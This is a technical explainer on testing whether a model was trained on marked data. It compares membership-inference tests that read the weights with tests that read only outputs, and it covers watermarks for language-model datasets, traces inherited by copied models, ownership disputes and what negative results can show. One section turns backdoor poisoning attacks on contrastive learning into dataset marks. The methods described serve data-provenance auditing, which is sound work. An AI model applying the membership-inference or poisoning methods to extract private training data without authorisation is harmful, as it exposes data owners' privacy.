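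By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no test is more powerful at a given false-alarm rate than one that flags a model when this ratio exceeds a cutoff. The ratio rises with the gap, so the best test is a cutoff on the gap. If the assumption held, no test on the weights could beat it, including the cosine test. (If the company trained on random crops, the losses in the formula are averages over crops, and the verifier should average in the same way.)

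However, zero isn't necessarily the right cutoff. The two explanations are equally likely at a gap of −TC/n. This break-even point always lies between the average gap of models trained on the originals and that of models trained on the marked versions, because the log-ratio can't, on average, favour the wrong explanation.

Suppose those averages are −0.06 and −0.02, and the break-even point is −0.04. With 1,000 pictures and T = 1, a gap of −0.03 would then make the marked versions about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as the originals, but a test with a cutoff of zero would miss this evidence.

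The cosine test's success on ImageNet with 1% of the images marked is not evidence against the theorem, because the published loss-gap test used a cutoff of zero rather than the best cutoff. Finding the best cutoff would require training many models on the company's data, with and without the marks.

The formula also assumes that a company that didn't train on the marked pictures trained on the originals. If the alternative is instead that the company never used the pictures, the same steps lead back to the membership test, which compares the total loss on the marked pictures with a calibration term. The originals then drop out of the formula, but the suspect model's losses on them can still serve as an estimate of that term that takes little compute. Because this estimate is imperfect, the right cutoff may again not be zero.

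### Why ordinary training breaks the assumption

The exponential rule applies to a training method that adds carefully designed noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Most networks are instead trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of the data. Suri and colleagues point out that these steps usually stay fairly large and that the noise comes from the choice of batch.

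The loss can be pictured as a valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. Under the exponential rule, the probability of the final weights depends only on their height in the valley, so they spread far along the floor and hardly at all up the sides. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise is stronger in the steep directions, which roughly cancels the stronger pull back towards the bottom. The final weights then spread about equally in all directions, and their probability depends mainly on their distance from the lowest point.

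Adding an image to the training data moves the lowest point slightly. The best test therefore compares the suspect's distance from two places, the lowest point with the image and the lowest point without it. To locate them, the verifier needs two quantities that a single loss doesn't provide:

- The gradient of the loss on the image shows how strongly the image pulls on each weight.
- The Hessian is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. It describes how steep the valley is in every direction.

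Multiplying the image's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian amounts to dividing it by the curvature of the loss, which gives how far the image moves the minimum. A gradient of the same size moves the minimum a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves sharply.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the loss is ten times as steep in the first as in the second. Without the heron photo, the loss is lowest at (0, 0). The photo pulls on each weight with a strength of 0.1, which moves the lowest point to (0.01, 0.1). The table shows two suspect models.

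| Suspect's weights | Distance from the lowest point without the photo | Distance from the lowest point with the photo |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Both suspect models have the same loss on the photo, because each has moved 0.1 in one weight and the two weights affect that loss equally. A test based on the loss therefore can't distinguish them. But the second model's weights are almost exactly where training on the photo would put them, while the first model's are closer to where training without it would.

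If training includes no penalty on large weights, the score that Suri and colleagues derive is

score = ℓ/(1 + μ) − (1/η) [‖s‖²/n + 2 r · s]

ℓ is the suspect's loss on the image, n is the number of training samples, η is the step size and μ is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next. The vector s is the inverse Hessian times the image's gradient. The vector r is the inverse Hessian times the average gradient of the other training data, and it measures how far the suspect is from the lowest point without the image. The expression in square brackets is n times the difference between the two squared distances, so the score rises as the suspect gets closer to the lowest point with the image.

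This theory also relies on idealised assumptions. It assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped near its minimum, that training has settled there, and that removing one sample changes neither the curvature nor the minimum loss. It also requires the minimum loss to be above zero, which is doubtful for large classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly. The theory doesn't give the size of the advantage from using parameters, and Suri and colleagues leave open how close the best possible output test could come to a test that uses them.

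### How much did the weights help in practice?

Suri and colleagues turned the score into a test, the Inverse Hessian Attack, and tried it on three kinds of small model:

- Purchase-100 has shopping records with 600 features, which a network with 32 hidden units sorts into 100 categories.
- MNIST-Odd has handwritten digits, which a linear model classifies as odd or even.
- FashionMNIST has pictures of clothing, which a network with six hidden units sorts into ten types.

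The comparison used 128 models per dataset, each trained on a random half of the data. The strongest output test was LiRA, by Carlini and colleagues. It trains reference models with and without a sample and checks which group the suspect model's confidence on that sample resembles more. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a random training sample outscores a random outside sample, and the share of training samples detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

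| Dataset | AUC: LiRA | AUC: inverse Hessian | Detected: LiRA | Detected: inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

On Purchase-100, access to the weights made a large difference at the low false-positive rate that matters for an accusation. On FashionMNIST, the difference in AUC (0.016) is smaller than the reported variation of about 0.02 for each method. LiRA did better on MNIST-Odd, which is a problem for the theory because Suri and colleagues chose that model as the one most likely to satisfy their assumptions.

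The inverse-Hessian test has two advantages over LiRA, since it uses the model's weights and every other record in the training set. To separate these advantages, Suri and colleagues gave an output test the same access to the other records. They took the test from *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021), which defines a model's leakage about a record by how well one can distinguish the model from others trained on the same data without that record. For each of 1,000 records, Suri and colleagues trained 100 models without the record and compared their losses with the suspect model's. On a smaller version of Purchase-100, this test had an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for the inverse-Hessian test.

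They conclude that most of the advantage comes from the weights, but the control was not very strong. It was an output test with knowledge of the other records, and it clearly did not make the best use of that knowledge, because LiRA reached 0.767 in the same comparison without it. Measured against LiRA, the advantage shrinks from 0.054 to 0.024.

The two tests often detected different records, which is a better sign that the weights hold separate information. At a false-positive rate of about 30%, LiRA detected 65% of 500 training records and the inverse-Hessian test detected 64%, but they gave the same verdict on only 44%. Two independent tests with these detection rates would have agreed on about 54%.

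The test depends heavily on knowing the rest of the training set. With only 90% of the other records, the AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.733, and the share detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 19% to 4%. With 20%, the AUC was 0.577. The test could perform even worse for the photographer, who knows 50,000 pictures and nothing about the company's other data.

The test is also harder to use on larger models, because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. It has about 500 million entries for the Purchase-100 network and more than 100 trillion for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights. An approximation that avoids storing the Hessian gave nearly the same results, but it took 85 seconds per record even on the small network. With a four-layer network on the smaller Purchase-100, the test's AUC was only 0.691, compared with 0.843 for LiRA. It rose to 0.768 after Suri and colleagues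 increased the damping, a constant added to the Hessian so that it can be inverted reliably. They know of no rule for choosing that constant before running the test.

### Tests on larger models

In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) ran the inverse-Hessian test on large image models pretrained on other data. LiRA did best in most settings. The exception was PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of tissue images, where the inverse-Hessian test did clearly better when there were many training images per class. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because the test is given all the other training records. They didn't give an output test the same records. In their main comparison, they trained only a new final layer, which for two classes has roughly 1,500 weights, so the result doesn't show that the method works on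 all the weights of a large network.

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, use a different property of trained networks and don't need the Hessian. In theory, the weights of a network that has fitted its training data are approximately a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training sample:

θ ≈ Σ λᵢ gᵢ

The gradient gᵢ shows how changing the weights would affect the network's margin on sample i, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The verifier computes these gradients for a large pool of candidates and finds the coefficients λᵢ that make their weighted sum best match the weights. Samples with large coefficients are probably training samples. The pool has to include at least part of the training data.

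The next table shows the share of training images detected at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The suspect models were ResNet-18s trained on 25,000 images from CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10. LiRA used 256 reference models.

| What LiRA lacks | LiRA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| The training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| A pool with only the right kind of images | 3.73% | 3.28% |
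| The share of the pool used for training | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

The output test did better than the weight test when the verifier knew how the company trained its model, and still did better when any one of three pieces of that knowledge was missing. The weight test did better only when all three were missing. Under those conditions, it also beat LiRA on CIFAR-10 (2.76% against 0.55%), on CIFAR-100 (14.86% against 7.90%), and on two other network designs.

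These results are compatible with the 2019 theorem, under which outputs are sufficient only for a verifier who knows the calibration term. LiRA's reference models estimate that term badly when they differ from the suspect model. On this evidence, the weights are useful in practice mainly because they can replace knowledge of how the company trained the model, which an outside verifier usually lacks.

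The evidence is less clear for language models. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a recent method that looks for training data in a model's internal states and attention patterns. By contrast, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that a test using only generated text matched or beat the best white-box methods. However, "white-box" in that paper may mean access to token probabilities rather than weights.

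Researchers still disagree on the general question. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes white-box tests as typically stronger. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) review only output tests, citing the 2019 theorem and the fact that attackers rarely have the weights. They cite the 2024 reply only for the accuracy of a Purchase-100 model. Their conclusion that membership inference is a weak threat to privacy therefore doesn't cover someone who holds the weights, as a court's expert might.

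### What this means for marks

None of these experiments used marked data, and marks make the verifier's task easier. A single record hardly changes which weights minimise the loss, but thousands of marked pictures push the weights in related directions. The verifier also has both versions of every picture.

Suri and colleagues' reasoning implies that the best test would check whether the company's weights are closer to the loss minimum for the marked versions or to the one for the originals. The direction between the two minima is roughly the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the loss gap. The photographer could compute that gradient from the pictures and the company's weights, but the Hessian and the two minima also depend on the company's other data.

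The cosine test avoids this problem by checking only the last layer for the carriers, so it misses any trace elsewhere in the network. A test that also used gradients might find marks that both the cosine test and the loss gap fail to detect. The verifier could again control the false-alarm rate by ranking the real carriers among decoys.

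## What does a positive or a negative result establish?

A positive result from a test with a known false-alarm rate is evidence that the suspect model carries the trace of a mark, but it doesn't show how the trace got there. A negative result shows only that this test found no trace, which is weak evidence that there is none if the test would probably have missed one.

### Direct and indirect use

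Suppose the photographer licenses the marked pictures to a museum, which trains a bird classifier on them and offers it online. A company sends 100,000 of its own photos to the museum's classifier and trains a new classifier on the answers. The new classifier may test positive even though the company has never had the photographer's pictures.

The copies that Tekgul and Asokan made of their ten marked-data models show how this can happen. The copies learned only from the models' answers to 100,000 ImageNet pictures, yet eight of the ten had a positive loss gap. Tekgul and Asokan attribute the two exceptions, with gaps of −0.020 and −0.033, to low accuracy. The parameter test detected five of the ten copies with held-out images and eight with marked images.

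The trace usually survives copying, which helps dataset owners but also means that a positive result can't show whether a company trained on the pictures or on another model's answers.

The strength of the trace also doesn't reliably distinguish a copied model from one trained directly on marked data. The copy of the model trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the data marked had a gap of 0.240, while the model trained directly on CIFAR-10 with 10% marked had a gap of 0.171.

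Whether a copy inherits a trace depends partly on which outputs it imitates. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), which studies marks that protect models, points out that a copy trained on a classifier's scores has no reason to reproduce a mark in its features, and vice versa. In *Radioactive Feedback*, however, Li and colleagues passed a mark to language models through numerical scores alone, without any marked answers to imitate.

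A company can also inherit a trace by building on someone else's feature extractor. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* describes extractors that researchers trained on marked CIFAR-10 pictures and then adapted to two other image collections using only unmarked data. With the most persistent of four marks, the adapted classifiers reacted to the mark more strongly than the CIFAR-10 classifiers did. The paper gives no figures for clean extractors on the new collections, so some of the increase may not come from the mark. Still, a company that downloaded such an extractor could test positive without knowing what data the extractor was trained on.

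The photographer would need other evidence, such as the company's download records, to establish direct use. Giving each licensee a differently marked version would also help, because the test could then show whose version the trace came from. *DAWN* (2019), a method for owners of prediction services, similarly registers a separate mark for each customer. Even so, a trace of the museum's version wouldn't show whether the museum had passed on the pictures or the company had copied the museum's classifier.

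### Which pictures, and how much did they matter?

The test for radioactive data checks whether a model's training included any marked data. It combines the evidence from all classes, so a positive result doesn't identify individual pictures.

The p-value doesn't measure how many pictures the company used. On ImageNet, Sablayrolles and colleagues found a log p-value of −12.63 for a ResNet-18 with 2% of the data marked and −13.01 for a VGG-16 with 5% marked. The evidence was almost equally strong, although the VGG-16 had trained on two and a half times as many marked pictures.

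An owner can get a more detailed answer by giving each part of the dataset its own mark, but each part is then harder to detect. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase 1,500 documents about fictional events, adding green-list marks. They divided the documents into two to 16 parts, each with its own key, and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mixtures that included some of the parts. For each part, they compared these models with ones trained on the unmarked versions.

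With 16 parts and one pass through the documents, a model trained on a marked part had a 57% chance of scoring higher than a clean one, where 50% is guessing. With four passes the chance was 84%, and with eight it was above 99.9%. With two parts, two passes were enough to separate the models completely, but that comparison included very few models.

Even if the photographer knew which pictures the company had used, they wouldn't know what those pictures contributed to the classifier. Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish membership (whether data was in the training set) from attribution (how particular training examples cause a model's behaviour). They argue that current fair-use disputes depend on membership. But compensation may depend on which individual works were used. *DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 25 ways to mark image datasets, reports that a $1.5 billion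 settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors set payments at around $3,000 per work. A single positive result for a whole collection couldn't support a claim for each work in it.

Positive results for several companies may also be weaker evidence than they seem. One of the two keys that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their larger experiments gave high scores even on some clean models. A guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all the keys the owner might have drawn, but the owner draws only one and uses it on every suspect. An unlucky draw could therefore lead to false alarms for many innocent companies. If the photographer tested five competitors and got five positive results, those results would not be independent pieces of evidence. Testing the key on a few models known to be clean would help reveal the problem.

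### Who owns the pictures?

A mark is evidence of who marked a copy of the data, and that person may not own the data. Someone could download the photographer's pictures, add new carriers and publish the result as their own. A model trained on that copy could test positive for the thief's mark, and perhaps for the photographer's as well.

To support a claim of ownership, the photographer must at least prove that the mark existed before the dispute. *DAWN* has each owner post a cryptographic commitment to the mark on a public, timestamped bulletin board. If two owners claim the same model, the one who posted first wins.

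That rule is risky for datasets, because a thief might register a mark before the photographer does. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), a paper on marks for models that process networks of linked data, sets out a more careful procedure. Before release, each claimant commits to the secret carriers and key, the decision threshold and the method for calibrating false alarms. This stops a claimant from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the result. In a dispute, an independent auditor checks the commitments and runs the tests. If exactly one claimant has a valid commitment and a positive result, the auditor may report that the evidence favours that claimant, but this doesn't settle legal ownership. If several claimants pass, or none does, the outcome is inconclusive, and an earlier timestamp isn't enough to break a tie.

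Ties may be common when several owners mark their data. Ren and colleagues found that most methods failed in such settings, either raising many false alarms for owners whose data was not involved or becoming less sensitive as the number of marks grew. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) concludes that a match may justify an investigation or support a notice to the other side, but that the outcome depends on the wider record. For the photographer, that record might include the original camera files and the licence contracts.

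### Why a negative result doesn't clear a model

A negative result is more reassuring when the test has more power. Suppose the photographer thinks there is a 50% chance that the company used the pictures, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the test would detect such use 80% of the time, a negative result lowers that chance to 17%. If the test would detect it 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 49%. The photographer usually can't tell how much power the test has, because that depends on how the company trained its model.

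Dilution is one common reason for low power. Tekgul and Asokan assume that the company trains on the complete marked dataset and nothing else. But suppose the photographer marked 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures and the company added a million bird pictures from other sources. The marked fraction would fall from 10% to less than 0.5%. On ImageNet, the loss gap needed a marked fraction of about 20%, so the output test would be expected to come back negative even if the company had used every picture.

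Other marks have similar limits. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* reports that seven of ten methods in *DWBench* failed when less than 1% of the data was marked. *PuzzleMark* (2026), a method for marking collections of code, did better. Its evidence weakened as the marked fraction fell from 1% to 0.1%, but only one of its marks failed. Diluting a collection of 410,000 samples that far would take 3.69 million more samples. A company might struggle to find that many samples of code but could easily have that many of web text.

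Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested heavier dilution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 10.5 billion tokens, including roughly 500,000 tokens of marked text (0.005%). When the marked text appeared once in training, the model's scores were indistinguishable from those of clean models. When it appeared 8 or 16 times, the test separated the two groups clearly if training had started from random weights, but less clearly if it had continued from the published model.

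Membership inference did much better on matching models trained on the unmarked versions of the documents. Even after a single training pass, it detected almost perfectly whether a model had trained on them. It used resources that an outside verifier would rarely have, including access to losses and either comparable unused text or a set of reference models. But its success suggests that a model can contain clear evidence of a text even when a test for the mark finds nothing.

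The test's result can also depend on how the verifier presents the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' training program packed several documents into each block of 4,096 tokens. In one setting, with four parts and two passes, the test perfectly separated models trained on marked text from clean ones when the verifier used the same blocks. When the verifier tested each document separately, as a real owner would probably have to, a model trained on marked text outscored a clean one only 72% of the time.

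### Missed marks in contrastive learning

*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* contains a particularly clear set of missed marks. Its subject is contrastive learning, in which a feature extractor learns from unlabelled pictures by giving similar features to two altered views of the same picture. The researchers turned four existing backdoor attacks into dataset marks:

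- SSL-Backdoor pastes a small patch onto pictures.
- CTRL adds a faint pattern to their colours.
- BLTO adds a pattern that a program has optimised for contrastive learning.
- NA pastes a patch onto one picture and joins it to another.

The experiments used marked versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and extractors trained with four methods: SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. They covered 16 suspect models for each combination of mark and dataset. Four of these models had trained on the marked data and 12 on other datasets. The output test adds the mark to a varied set of pictures and measures how much the average cosine similarity between the model's outputs increases. The table gives this increase for feature vectors.

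| Mark | CIFAR-10: four marked-data models | CIFAR-10: highest clean model | ImageNet100: four marked-data models | ImageNet100: highest clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 0.054 to 0.157 | 0.055 | 0.004 to 0.006 | 0.004 |
| CTRL | 0.007 to 0.315 | 0.011 | 0.0001 to 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| BLTO | 0.074 to 0.132 | 0.044 | 0.110 to 0.239 | 0.119 |
| NA | 0.136 to 0.558 | 0.103 | 0.144 to 0.599 | 0.047 |

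The paper reports that SSL-Backdoor and CTRL failed on ImageNet100 with all four training methods, and that CTRL also failed on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2. That makes nine misses among 32 models trained on marked data. The paper attributes SSL-Backdoor's failures to its fixed-size patch, which covered much less of an ImageNet100 picture than of a CIFAR-10 picture.

Some of these misses may be due to the threshold more than to the lack of a trace. In three of four cases for SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet100, the marked-data model had the largest increase among the four models trained by the same method. This is only weak evidence of a trace, because the differences are tiny and the clean models had trained on other pictures, but a threshold designed for much larger increases would miss such a trace. For BLTO on ImageNet100, one clean model reached 0.119, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging it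 would also miss the marked-data model, at 0.110.

Weak fitting is another likely cause. In all six combinations where a mark worked with at least some training methods, the trace was weakest with MoCo v2, which also produced the least accurate extractors. On ImageNet100, for example, the clean MoCo v2 extractor was 32% accurate, compared with 43% to 51% for the others. But with only four training methods to compare, something else about MoCo v2 could be the cause.

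The verdict also depended on the form of the output. With BLTO on ImageNet100, adding the mark raised the similarity of the SimCLR model's features by 0.22. With only the predicted labels of a classifier built on the same extractor, the similarity fell by 0.20. A verifier would have accused the company based on the features but not based on the labels alone.

Later training can also weaken a trace. After the researchers adapted the SimCLR extractor with the CTRL mark to the two other collections, the increase in similarity between its predicted probabilities fell from 0.31 to 0.10 and 0.12. By contrast, the trace of the marks in *Radioactive Feedback* remained detectable after continued training.

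### How to report a negative result

A negative result is more informative if the verifier states what the test could have detected. The verifier can measure this by training several models on known amounts of marked data and counting the detections. For example, Huang, Gong and Reiter's parameter test detected all 20 of their CIFAR-100 models with 10% of the data marked. If the test's true detection rate were below 86%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of detecting all 20. A negative result for a similar model would therefore be fairly strong evidence that its training data was not 10% marked.

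That conclusion would not extend to a model trained on 1% marked data or by a very different method. It would be even weaker for small datasets with few classes, where the parameter test missed four models that the output test detected. Neither Sablayrolles and colleagues nor Tekgul and Asokan settle whether their tests would work against a model owner who tries to defeat them.

### What each test costs

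The loss-gap test reveals some of the marked pictures to the company. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data marked, Tekgul and Asokan needed 50 pairs, or 100 pictures, half of them marked. With 20% marked, they needed fewer than 20 pictures.

Tekgul and Asokan argue that the company couldn't easily reconstruct the other marks, because each picture carries a different one. But the company would learn which of the submitted pictures were marked, so the photographer should use new pairs for any later test. With 5,000 marked pictures, the photographer could run about 100 tests of this size. Smaller gaps would require more pairs per test, so fewer tests would be possible.

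For language models, the number of queries can be the larger burden. Reading mode can take one query per token, so scoring 500,000 tokens could take 500,000 queries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this costly in practice, but they found that ordinary generated text gave evidence that was too weak at the small fractions of marked data they studied.

A parameter test on held-out images doesn't reveal any marked pictures, but the verifier needs access to the weights, which requires the company's consent, an open release of the model or a legal order. The company may object that its weights are a trade secret. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors can run any test on a model but can't copy its parameters. The company could provide this access through a restricted software interface or in a secure room, with legal penalties for leaks.

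To run the cosine test, the verifier needs only the weights of the last layer and the feature vectors that the model produces for the held-out images. For a ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes, the last layer has 512,000 weights, less than 5% of the total. A company might hand these over more readily than the full model, but an independent expert would still have to check that they came from the classifier the company sells.
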